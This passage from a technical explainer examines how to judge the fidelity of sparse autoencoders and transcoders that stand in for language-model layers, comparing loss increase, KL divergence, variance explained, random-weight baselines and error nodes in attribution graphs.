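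A tenfold cut in compute raises the loss by a modest amount, so the 10% does not mean that the SAE lost 90% of what GPT-4 knows. It also does not mean that the spliced GPT-4 behaves like a particular smaller model, because two models with the same average loss can fail on different tokens. A smaller model would probably be somewhat worse at many things, whereas the spliced GPT-4 might be almost as good as the original on most text and much worse wherever the SAE lacks a feature.

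The figure covers one SAE at one location, five-sixths of the way through the network, and Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens in all their experiments. The figure also can't be compared directly with one for a much smaller model. Loss curves tend to flatten as compute grows, so the same loss increase corresponds to a larger proportional reduction in compute for a larger model.

### What the loss can miss

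The loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose the models assign these invented probabilities after "Someone who handles financial records is", and the passage continues with "an".

| Next token | Original model | Spliced model |
|---|---|---|
| "an" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "the" | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| "a" | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The loss on this token is 0.69 nats for both models, so the loss increase is zero. But the spliced model is four times as likely as the original to write "a", which researchers studying the choice between "a" and "an" would want to know.

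KL divergence detects the change because it compares the whole distributions. With $p$ for the original model's probabilities and $q$ for the spliced model's,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} = 0.5\ln 1 + 0.4\ln 4 + 0.1\ln\tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.42 \text{ nats}$$

KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Averaging the loss over much more text would eventually reveal the same change. Whenever the text continued with "the", the loss would rise by 1.39 nats, and whenever it continued with "a", the loss would fall by 1.39 nats. If the three words followed this context as often as the original model expects, the average increase would be

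$$0.4 \times 1.39 - 0.1 \times 1.39 \approx 0.42$$

The loss increase and the KL divergence agree on average when the original model's probabilities match the true frequencies in the text. They can differ on a handful of prompts, or when the original model is systematically wrong about something.

Loss can fall even when the stand-in misrepresents the original model, which matters for interpretability. Suppose the original model assigns too much probability to some word, and the stand-in fails to reproduce this error. Splicing in the stand-in then improves the predictions and lowers the loss, but the KL divergence from the original model's predictions goes up because the stand-in is less faithful to the network it is supposed to explain.

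In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on ESM2, a language model for protein sequences. They tested how well a simple classifier could recognise protein families from the last MLP layer's output, and scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the classifier finds more of a family's members with fewer false alarms. Among families where ESM2 itself scored below 0.5, the version with the CLT averaged 0.40, slightly above ESM2's 0.39. Small sets of features chosen from the CLT reached 0.43.

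Tsui and colleagues suggest that the CLT removes noise from ESM2's computation. Selection could also produce the result, because if we pick cases where one noisy score is low, a second noisy score will tend to be higher. Either way, the CLT is not reproducing ESM2's failures, which may be welcome in protein design but is a defect in an explanation of ESM2.

A simpler measure is top-token agreement, the share of positions at which both models have the same most likely next token. It is easy to understand but does not measure differences in the rest of the distribution. In the table above, both models rank "an" first despite a KL divergence of 0.42. Top-token agreement can also exaggerate trivial changes. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40 and the spliced model swaps them, the models count as disagreeing, although the KL divergence is only about 0.0002. Reporting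 KL divergence alongside top-token agreement guards against these problems.

### Replacing every MLP layer at once

In a full replacement model, errors compound from layer to layer, because only the earliest stand-in receives its true input.

Let $x$ be the input that an MLP layer would receive in the original model and $\tilde{x}$ the altered input that its transcoder receives instead. The total error in the transcoder's output is

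$$\text{TC}(\tilde{x}) - \text{MLP}(x) = \big[\text{TC}(\tilde{x}) - \text{MLP}(\tilde{x})\big] + \big[\text{MLP}(\tilde{x}) - \text{MLP}(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the transcoder's own error on its input. The published error rate may understate this error, because researchers measured it on the original model's activations, and $\tilde{x}$ may not resemble any of them. The second bracket would remain even with a perfect transcoder, since the original MLP would also respond differently to an altered input. The total error then enters the residual stream and alters the next layer's input.

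Attention can make reconstruction errors worse, because the heads compute their attention patterns from the altered vectors and may take information from the wrong tokens. Small errors at individual layers can therefore add up to a large error in the output, but they might also partly cancel or might not affect later layers much. There is no simple way to calculate the total error from the layers' separate scores, so researchers have to run the full replacement model to measure it.

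An experiment in *DifFRACT* shows how strongly a network can amplify a small disturbance. The image generator FLUX.1[schnell] starts from noise and runs the same network four times, each time bringing the result closer to a finished image. In one of the four runs, the experimenters replaced part of the network, added the reconstruction errors back, and held attention fixed, so the altered run differed from the original only by numerical rounding.

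They compared the final latents, the numbers that the generator decodes into an image. When they altered the last run, the mean squared difference was 0.000079. When they altered the first and let the original network carry out the other three, it was 0.025, about 300 times as large. Some of that gap may come from larger rounding errors in the first run, and repeated runs of an image generator differ from successive layers of a language model. Still, most of the growth probably happened inside the original network, which contained no stand-ins.

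### Where the errors build up

Tsui and colleagues compared three ways of running their CLT in place of ESM2's MLP layers. They used a small version of ESM2 with six layers and 8 million parameters. The CLT had 3,200 features per layer, of which 16 were active at a time.

In the direct version, the CLT's encoders read the true residual stream at every layer, and the decoders add up their contributions to the last MLP's output, so errors can't compound. In the sequential version, each layer's reconstruction feeds into the next layer, but the attention outputs stay at the values the original ESM2 computed. In the full version, ESM2 also recomputes attention from the altered residual stream.

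The direct version performed best, followed by the sequential version, and the full version did much worse than either. The sequential and full versions differ only in whether attention is recomputed, so much of the damage in the full version must come through attention. If the same is true of large language models, training better transcoders for the MLP layers may help less than making the transcoders robust to the inputs that altered attention produces.

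The paper's headline result, that the CLT recovers 82% to 89% of ESM2's performance, comes from the sequential version, a hybrid that still receives correct attention outputs at every layer. On protein families, the hybrid's average F1 score was 0.82, which is 89% of ESM2's 0.92. For predictions of how mutations affect a protein's function, the hybrid's correlation with laboratory measurements was 0.41, which is 82% of ESM2's 0.50.

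Here too, the percentage depends on the baseline. Each family's data contained four non-members for every member, so a classifier that labeled everything a member would have an F1 of about 0.33. With that score as the baseline instead of zero, the hybrid recovers about 83% on protein families.

Per-layer transcoders trained with the same settings did much worse on families, with an F1 of 0.50, but nearly as well on function, with a correlation of 0.38. The CLT may do better partly because its early features can write directly to the last MLP's output, which is the only thing these tests measure.

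### The 50% agreement figure

The best-known result for a full replacement model of a language model is the 50% top-token agreement that Ameisen and colleagues report for their largest CLT on the 18-layer research model. The CLT replaced all 17 MLP layers (the first layer has none). Agreement improved as the CLT grew and was higher than for per-layer transcoders.

The test kept only tokens for which the original model's top choice was correct and its confidence was below 80%, because agreement on very predictable tokens, such as the second half of a common name, would reveal little. The replacement model got half of the remaining tokens wrong.

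We can't convert the 50% into an agreement rate for ordinary text. The test is harder because it leaves out tokens that the original model predicted confidently. If, say, these easy tokens were as common as the selected ones and the models agreed on 95% of them, agreement across both groups would be about 73%. But the test also leaves out tokens that the original model got wrong. The original model often spreads its probability over several options on such tokens, so agreement there may well be below 50%.

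Nor does the figure carry over to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose CLT had a much larger reconstruction error.

Ameisen and colleagues call the 50% remarkable, but also say that a significant gap remains between the replacement model and the original. Both descriptions seem fair. Errors compounding over seventeen layers could easily have produced nonsense. However, on a test prompt picked at random, the replacement model has an even chance of giving a different answer from the original. A diagram of how it reached that answer would then explain something the original model did not do. This is the practical reason for adding the errors back when studying a single prompt.

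### Fidelity reports from 2026

Some recent papers report much higher figures. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen-3 models handle an agent's memory, meaning facts about a user that software stores between conversations. It uses the per-layer transcoders released by Hanna and Ameisen and reports top-token agreement of up to 98.7%. The figures in the table below are not directly comparable, because the tests differ in almost every respect.

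| Study | What the stand-ins replaced | Attention | Errors added back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | All 17 MLPs of a research model | Recomputed | No | 50% top-token agreement |
| Tsui and colleagues | All 6 MLPs of a protein model | Original outputs | No | 82% to 89% of task performance |
| *DifFRACT*, full replacement | 32 MLPs of an image generator | Recomputed | No | Mean cosine similarity of 0.78 |
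| *DifFRACT*, one run at a time | The same 32 MLPs | Fixed | Yes | Mean cosine similarity of 0.985 to 1.0 |
| Mao and colleagues | The MLPs of four Qwen-3 models | Not specified | Not specified | 97.3% to 98.7% top-token agreement |

The two *DifFRACT* rows use the same transcoders. Cosine similarity compares the final latents of the original and modified generators, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The tests covered 512 prompts. If both sets of latents have the same overall length, a similarity of 0.78 means the squared distance between them is about 43% of the squared length of either. This is a large numerical difference, although the images keep their composition and style.

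Replacing 32 MLPs also leaves most of FLUX.1[schnell] unchanged. Its first 19 blocks process the image and the text prompt separately, with one MLP for each. Transcoders replaced both MLPs in 16 of these blocks, while the other three and the 38 later blocks ran as normal. The paper concludes that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis. That may be right for broad features of an image, such as which objects appear and where, but it is harder to defend for textures and small details, which the full replacement got wrong. To interpret the 0.78, we would also want to know how similar the latents are for two unrelated prompts, or when the 32 MLPs contribute nothing. Loss recovered has the same baseline problem.

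Mao and colleagues' 98.7% applies to the smallest and largest of their four models, which have 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The two in between reached 97.3%. Each figure is an average over three memory operations: extracting facts from a conversation, deciding what to do with a stored fact, and answering a question from memory. Each operation had 50 prompts, with one token position compared per prompt, so the percentages correspond to 148 and 146 matches out of 150, a difference of two prompts.

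The positions were also unusually constrained, because each prompt ended with the opening of a structured record that the model had to continue. For the decision about a stored fact, the instructions allowed only four answers: add, update, delete or none. A replacement model can agree with the original far more easily here than on Anthropic's test, which kept only tokens the original was unsure of. High agreement is relevant to a study of these prompts, but it is weak evidence of how well the transcoders would do on other text.

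More seriously, Mao and colleagues do not say whether the replacement model in this test included error terms. The local replacement model they used to trace circuits did, and a model with error terms should match the original, apart from rounding, however poor its transcoders are.

The KL divergences make me suspect that the errors were included. They average between 0.0004 and 0.0026 nats, calculated over the 100 highest-scoring tokens. A divergence of 0.0026 is about what we would get if a choice between two equally likely tokens shifted from 50–50 to 54–46. I would be surprised if replacing every MLP in a model with at least 28 layers changed the output so little, given how badly errors compounded in the other studies. Rounding could produce differences this small, and could occasionally flip two nearly tied tokens, because the experiments used a 16-bit number format with only two to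 three significant digits. But it remains unclear whether the errors were included, because the constrained prompts might also explain part of the low divergence. The output has little room to change when one token already has nearly all the probability.

Whether the replacement model ran with error terms affects one of the paper's main findings. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, Mao and colleagues found features that mattered for deciding what to do with a stored fact, but no detectable contribution from the features they had traced for extracting facts or answering questions. They argue that the 98.7% agreement rules out poor transcoders as the explanation. If the replacement model ran without error terms, this argument has some force, because the transcoders were good enough to produce nearly the same answers on their own. If it ran with them, the argument fails, because the error terms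 could contain the missing computation. Running the same 150 prompts without error terms, and with attention recomputed, would show which case applies.

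## Choosing between variance explained and downstream loss

Variance explained depends only on the size of the reconstruction errors. KL divergence and the loss increase also depend on their direction, because later layers respond strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all in others. The same SAE can therefore look excellent on one kind of measure and poor on the other, and a paper that reports only one may be reporting the more favorable result.

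### How the measures come apart

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $u$ and $v$, which vary independently around zero. The variance of $u$ is 99. Since $v$ is always 1 or −1, its variance is 1. The later layers use only $v$, and the logit for "an" minus the logit for "a" is $3v$. If these are the only possible next words, the original model gives "an" a probability of 95% when $v$ is 1 and 5% when $v$ is −1.

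| Reconstruction | Variance explained | Probability of "an" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(u, 0)$ | 99% | Always 50% | 0.50 nats |
| $(0, v)$ | 1% | 95% or 5%, as in the original | 0 |

A replacement model that keeps only $u$ explains nearly all the variance but cannot choose between "a" and "an", while one that keeps only $v$ gets every output right even though it explains only 1% of the variance.

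The general relation is simple when the error $e$ is small:

$$\text{squared error} = e^\top e, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top F\, e$$

The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to a small change in each direction. Squared error gives every direction the same weight, while KL divergence weights each direction by its effect on the output. The two measures rank stand-ins differently when one has errors mostly in sensitive directions and another has errors mostly in insensitive ones. Real reconstruction errors are often too large for the approximation to be accurate, but their effect on the output still depends on their direction.

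GPT-2 Small has a direction much like $u$. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) took the direction in which activations vary most just before layer 10, which is almost exactly the direction of the massive activation on the first token. On all later tokens, they replaced the activation's component in this direction with one from an unrelated passage. The KL divergence from the original model was only 0.01 nats, the lowest among the 30 leading directions. An ordinary SAE still reproduced the component accurately. It also had a cluster of 593 features pointing away from that direction, compared with two in an SAE trained partly on the model's outputs.

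Braun and colleagues also found that an SAE can reconstruct activations poorly and still raise the loss little more than an ordinary SAE does. They trained an SAE purely to preserve GPT-2 Small's outputs. Just before layer 10, its reconstructions were on average only 15% as long as the true activations (leaving out the first token), so the squared error must average at least 72% of the squared length. Replacing the activations with these reconstructions raised the loss by 0.131 nats, compared with 0.122 for an ordinary SAE whose reconstructions were 91% of full length. Normalisation explains part of this, because it largely undoes the shrinking before later layers use the vector.

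*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which describes SAEs for Qwen3 models, reports both kinds of measure for this reason. The paper also reports that a larger SAE does not always preserve the model's performance better. On attention outputs, SAEs with 65,000 features recovered performance less consistently than SAEs with 16,000 when both had the same number of active features.

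### Gurnee's comparison with random errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether an SAE's errors do more damage than random errors of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim later repeated the experiment and challenged its interpretation in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024).

Gurnee ran GPT-2 Small on 2 million tokens and used publicly available SAEs to reconstruct its residual stream activations. For each activation, he also picked a random point as far from the original as the SAE's reconstruction was. He substituted the reconstruction and the random point into the model in separate runs and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The KL divergence from the original probabilities was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high for the reconstruction as for the random point, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

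Gurnee found that the gap did not come from the SAE shrinking its reconstructions or from a few extreme tokens. It also didn't depend on errors accumulating over a passage, since the SAE still had more than twice the KL divergence on a token when only that token's activation was replaced. He called the errors pathological and concluded that reducing the reconstruction error further might not make SAEs more faithful.

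Whether "pathological" is fair depends on what the random points represent. For random errors that are equally likely to point in any direction, the approximation above gives an average of

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \frac{\|e\|^2}{2d}\,\text{tr}(F)$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, 768 in GPT-2 Small, and $\text{tr}(F)$ adds up the sensitivities of all of them. The baseline is therefore the model's average sensitivity over every possible direction. But real activations vary a great deal in some directions and very little in others, and the model had little reason to learn to respond to directions that its activations barely use. Random errors spend much of their length on those directions, so they are an easy standard to lose to.

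Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that perturbations in uniformly random directions affected GPT-2 Small much less than perturbations toward random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They concluded that uniform noise is a bad baseline.

Their replacement had a flaw of its own. They moved from the original activation $x$ toward another vector, in the direction

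$$d = x_{\text{other}} - x$$

Moving this way adds something new and also removes part of what was already there. Lee and Heimersheim found that the removal tends to increase the effect on the output, which makes the comparison with SAE errors unfair. They switched to the difference between two vectors that were both unrelated to the original activation:

$$d = x_1 - x_2$$

In one version $x_1$ and $x_2$ were random vectors with realistic covariance, and in the other they were real activations from other passages. Lee and Heimersheim first confirmed that SAE errors do far more damage than uniform noise. The difference mostly disappeared when they compared SAE errors with their new baselines. At layer 6 the SAE errors and the covariance-matched errors had nearly the same KL divergence, though the comparison varied at other layers for reasons they couldn't explain. Heimersheim also wrote in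 a note added to the earlier report that he was less confident in its result about sensitive directions.

Gurnee's measurement still holds, but his strongest interpretation of it does not. SAE errors are not unusually harmful compared with other errors that resemble differences between real activations. This is only mildly reassuring, because the part of an activation that an SAE misses can affect the model about as much as ordinary content does. It fits the finding of Engels and colleagues that SAE errors are structured rather than noisy. An error's length alone is still a poor guide to the damage it does, since errors of equal length had very different effects depending on their direction.

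There is also evidence that activations with a similar average effect on the model can differ in other ways. Real activations in GPT-2 sit on plateaus, where perturbations barely change the output until they reach a certain size. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations out of SAE features and found no such plateaus around them. The model therefore responds to these combinations differently from its own activations in at least one respect. All of these experiments used GPT-2 Small or an unspecified GPT-2, so the ratios may not carry over to current models.

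### Training on the outputs

If squared error gives weight to the wrong directions, an obvious remedy is to train the SAE on the outputs instead. Braun and colleagues did this with what they call end-to-end SAEs. During training they splice in the SAE's output and adjust only the SAE's weights to minimise

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = D_{\text{KL}} + \phi\,\|z\|_1$$

where $z$ is again the list of feature activations and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. This objective allows the SAE to reach the right output by an unusual route through the later layers. A second version therefore adds the squared errors that the splice causes in those layers:

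$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}} = D_{\text{KL}} + \phi\,\|z\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|^2$$

The SAE is at layer $l$ of $L$, $a^{(k)}$ is the original activation at a later layer, $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ is that layer's activation after the SAE is spliced in, and $\beta$ is the weight of the new term. The results below compare three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that had similar loss increases.

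| Training target | Active features per token | Features in use | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence and later-layer errors | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active features, both new types of SAE increased loss by less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAE did. In automated tests, the features of the version trained with later-layer errors were at least as interpretable as ordinary ones. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, and Braun and colleagues suggested that an ordinary SAE could be a good starting point for the slower method. Short KL fine-tuning takes this idea further by training on reconstruction for most of the run and adding KL divergence only at the end.

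The SAE trained on KL divergence alone gave final outputs as good as the ordinary SAE's, but its errors at every later layer were much larger. Training it twice from different random starting points also produced quite different features. Braun and colleagues infer that many different feature sets can produce the same outputs by different paths. Adding the later-layer errors to the objective largely fixed both problems.

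Lee and Heimersheim found a further warning sign when they moved activations along the error direction of end-to-end SAEs. The KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. For scale, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. Among SAEs with similar sparsity, feature directions from the one trained on KL divergence alone had the least effect on the output. Lee and Heimersheim suspect this SAE lowers its KL divergence by using directions that real activations seldom occupy, but note that comparing at equal sparsity may be unfair to it.

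Braun and colleagues anticipate the objection that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They reply that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This is a persuasive reason for choosing a training method, but it does not restore the measure's value as evidence.

A low KL divergence is informative when an SAE was trained only to reconstruct activations. Its training didn't reward preserving the model's outputs, so the natural explanation is that it captured the information later layers use. If the SAE was trained to minimise KL divergence, a low value mainly shows that the training worked. Testing on new text doesn't help much, because an SAE that bypasses the original computation could achieve a low KL divergence there too.

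The same reasoning applies to variance explained for ordinary SAEs and transcoders, whose training minimises squared error. Each measure is most informative about a replacement model that wasn't trained to optimise it. An SAE trained on both the outputs and the later-layer errors has to be judged by other evidence, such as agreement between training runs or experiments on the original model.

### Good scores without the right features

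Neither measure directly tests whether a replacement model has found the features the original model uses. No one has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from features they had chosen.

In one experiment, each activation was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The SAEs had the correct number of features and sparsity target. In the more realistic setting, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%.

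Much of this gap comes from how the two figures count rare features. Variance explained gives more weight to features that are active more often, while the recovery rate counts every feature once. In this experiment, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activations. An SAE that finds only those features can explain much of the variance, and Korznikov and colleagues report that the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features.

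When all 3,200 features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, so differences in frequency can't explain this result. BatchTopK found close matches for just 3 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. The other three designs must have achieved their good reconstructions with features that were not the true ones.

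The artificial task is harder than real SAE training in that it packs 20 active features into 100 dimensions, whereas the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B mostly used 80 to 320 active features in 2,304 dimensions. It is easier in that the artificial features occur independently of one another. The experiment shows that high variance explained does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features, but we can't use it to estimate what share of real features an SAE recovers.

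### Stand-ins with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations with some of the SAEs' weights held at or near random values. A normally trained SAE should easily beat these SAEs on any test that measures whether an SAE has learned meaningful features. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
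|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing test picks the single feature that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how well it classifies new examples. The editing test swaps feature values to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving other facts alone. A third test uses one language model to describe what activates a feature and another to predict from that description where the feature will fire. The trained SAE scored 0.90 on this test, and the version with a decoder close to its random initialization scored 0.88.

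The paper's abstract says that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The 0.69 comes from the SAE with a random decoder, and the 0.73 comes from the SAE with a decoder near its random start. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on both tests. Guessing would score 0.50 on probing, so a probing score of 0.659 is only about 72% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. Across three model layers and three training runs each, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

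The decoder kept near its random start is also not entirely random, because its vectors can learn a good deal about true features without matching them. Each vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which still lets it reach 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to that start. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this objection by tightening the limit to 0.95, which reduced the possible similarity to about 0.31. The editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637.

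An SAE can also score well on downstream loss without being free to learn its features from scratch. The versions with a fully random decoder or encoder did modestly worse on loss and KL divergence than trained SAEs, while the version kept near its random initialization matched or sometimes beat trained SAEs of the older ReLU type.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had earlier randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They found broadly similar SAE quality scores for trained transformers and transformers with random weights.

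### Weak SAEs or weak tests

Trained SAEs might score close to random baselines because they have learned little, or because the tests are too crude to detect what they have learned. Chanin (2026) found evidence that the tests are crude in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of SAEBench, the benchmark suite from which Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing tests. He ran the one-feature probing test five times on the same SAE, for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, and concluded that two single scores must differ by at least 0.035 to show a real difference, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72.

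Two other SAEBench tests were worse because their scores could fall as an SAE trained for longer. None of the tests distinguished SAEs as cleanly as squared error did. Korznikov and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their trained SAEs significantly beat the random versions on variance explained in all 30 comparisons.

Variance explained is a precise way to compare replacement models trained on the same activations, but it does not show that their features are the right ones. Chanin makes the general point that a score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing.

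Better tests may help. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used the vision model CLIP and images with human-labelled concepts. Some of its scores, based on matching features to the labels, clearly separated trained SAEs from an untrained SAE and from random activations. Another score was better for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

Longer training may help too. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, but separate training runs kept converging toward the same features for more than 1,000 epochs. A developer who stops training when variance explained levels off could stop long before the features are reproducible.

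Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs, and that seems right. They did not test transcoders, so we don't know how close a transcoder with random parts would come to a trained one. Anyone who wants to base a claim on a transcoder's scores could find out by training a version with random parts and comparing the two.

### Matching the measure to the claim

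For a claim about what an activation contains, such as "this vector contains information about accountants," variance explained is the better main metric. An activation can contain information that has no effect on the next token, and reconstructing that information barely improves KL divergence. Variance explained should be calculated without massive activations, for the reasons Delisle and Tan give. Even when it is high, the reconstructions could be missing the information about accountants, so researchers can also train a classifier to detect accountants from the original activations and check whether it still works on the reconstructions.

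KL divergence is a better main metric than variance explained for a claim about what caused an output, such as "information about accountants made the model write 'an'." If splicing in the reconstruction destroys the preference for "an", the features in the reconstruction cannot be the whole cause, however much variance they explain. A low KL divergence is weaker evidence that those features are the cause, because the replacement model may preserve the output through a different mechanism.

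Many claims based on replacement models are about steps between the input and the output, such as one feature activating another ten layers later. A good final output doesn't show that those steps are right. The later-layer errors that Braun and colleagues measured are more useful because they show whether the spliced model passes through roughly the same activations as the original. Scores computed from attribution graphs also evaluate these steps on a single prompt, but they depend on how the graph treats reconstruction errors.

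### One behaviour in a large average

A small increase in average loss can hide a large increase on a few tokens, especially for rare behaviours. If a behaviour affects one token in 10,000 and splicing in an SAE raises the loss on those tokens by 5 nats, the average rises by only 0.0005 nats, which is too small to notice next to the 0.145-nat increase from the ordinary SAE for GPT-2 Small. Variance explained has the same problem. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000 and accounts for a tenth of the typical variance when active, losing it reduces variance explained by only 0.001 percentage points.

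Rare behaviours are probably at greater risk than the average suggests, because the SAEs in the artificial experiment missed rare features first. Gurnee's results also varied widely between tokens. Many reconstructions did about as well as random errors of the same length, and many others far worse.

The remedy is to measure the behaviour itself. On a single accountant prompt, a stand-in that always prefers "an" would look perfect, so the test needs pairs of prompts that call for different answers. Let $m$ be the score for "an" minus the score for "a". Then the share of the behaviour that survives is

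$$\text{contrast retained} = \frac{m_{\text{spliced}}(\text{accountant}) - m_{\text{spliced}}(\text{teacher})}{m_{\text{original}}(\text{accountant}) - m_{\text{original}}(\text{teacher})}$$

If the original model's values are 4 and −3 and the spliced model's are 1.5 and −2, the difference between the two values falls from 7 to 3.5, so the stand-in retains 50% of it. Both models choose the right article on both prompts, so top-token agreement is 100%.

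The figures for ordinary text are still needed when a replacement model does well on these prompts. A replacement model tuned to a handful of prompts could score well on them while describing the rest of the original model badly, and its features would be poor evidence about how the original model works in general.

### The numbers to report

Four measurements, together with the number of active features per token, would prevent most flattering choices.

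| Measurement | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Variance explained without massive activations, at each layer in the claim | Credit for a few huge values, or for layers that are easy to reconstruct |
| KL divergence on ordinary text with no errors added back, beside the KL divergence when the mean replaces the activation | A match created by the error terms, or a baseline that breaks the model |
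| Contrast retained on prompts that show the behaviour | A rare failure hidden in an average |
| The same three figures for a version with a random, fixed decoder | Scores that any large set of features could reach |

A paper should report the number of active features alongside variance explained and downstream loss, because nearly every score improves when more features are active. It should also say which of these quantities the replacement model was trained to optimise, since those are the weakest evidence.

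The random version takes the most compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE, which is manageable, but training a second cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features would take a lot of compute. A developer could instead train small versions of both the transcoder and its random counterpart and report the gap between their scores. That gap would be only a rough guide to the gap at full size, but it would show whether the scores depend on learned features at all.

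## Error nodes and frozen attention in attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a local replacement model computes its output on one prompt. Researchers add reconstruction errors back to that model, and these appear in the graph as error nodes, which can account for a large share of the influence on the output.

### Building the local replacement model

Suppose we want to explain why Qwen-3 14B writes "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is". Building the attribution graph with per-layer transcoders takes four steps.

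1. Run the original model on the prompt. At every layer and every token, record the MLP's input $x$ and its output $\text{MLP}(x)$.
2. Give each recorded input to that layer's transcoder and compute the error, $e = \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$.
3. Record every attention pattern, and the number by which each normalisation step divided its input.
4. Run a new model in which each MLP's output is the transcoder's output plus the stored $e$, while attention and normalisation use the recorded values.

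Qwen-3 14B has 40 layers, so a prompt of ten tokens requires 400 error vectors. The procedure for a CLT is the same.

As Hanna and Ameisen point out, the stored errors fit only this one input.

Step 4 also leaves the activation functions inside the transcoders as the model's only nonlinear operations. Attention with a fixed pattern only adds up linearly transformed vectors, and normalisation with a fixed divisor only rescales them.

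### Why the outputs always match

Write $\tilde{x}$ for the input that a transcoder receives in the local replacement model. In the first layer $\tilde{x} = x$, because both models start from the same tokens and use the same attention patterns. The corrected output is then

$$\text{TC}(\tilde{x}) + e = \text{TC}(x) + \big[\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\big] = \text{MLP}(x)$$

Because the transcoder's output cancels, the residual stream after the first layer is the same in both models. The second layer therefore receives its original input, and the same cancellation happens there. Repeating the argument through the last layer shows that the two models give every possible next token the same probability.

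The local replacement model's agreement with the original model on the prompt is no evidence for the features, because the two would agree whatever the transcoders computed. If every transcoder returned zero for every input, each error would equal the MLP's whole output, and the local replacement model would just reuse the MLP outputs recorded from the original. It would still give "an" exactly the right probability, without using a single feature.

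Adding the errors back is still useful because the transcoders then receive the original model's activations as input, rather than a residual stream distorted by earlier errors. The features in the graph therefore respond to what the original model computed. Researchers can also use the graph to measure how much of the output depends on what the transcoders failed to reconstruct.

### Nodes and edges

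An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. There is one error node for each layer and token position. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source program for building these graphs. By default, the program includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller number covers 95% of the probability.

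An edge shows how much one node contributes directly to another. Ameisen and colleagues define the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much one unit of that activation adds to the target's input. This weight covers every linear route between the two nodes, through the residual stream and through the fixed attention heads. It leaves out routes through other features, which have edges of their own.

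For the prompt being analyzed, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its preactivation (its value before the activation function), apart from any constant bias. For example, if a feature that promotes "an" has a preactivation of 8, it might receive 5 from the *accountant* feature, 1 from a token and 2 from an error node.

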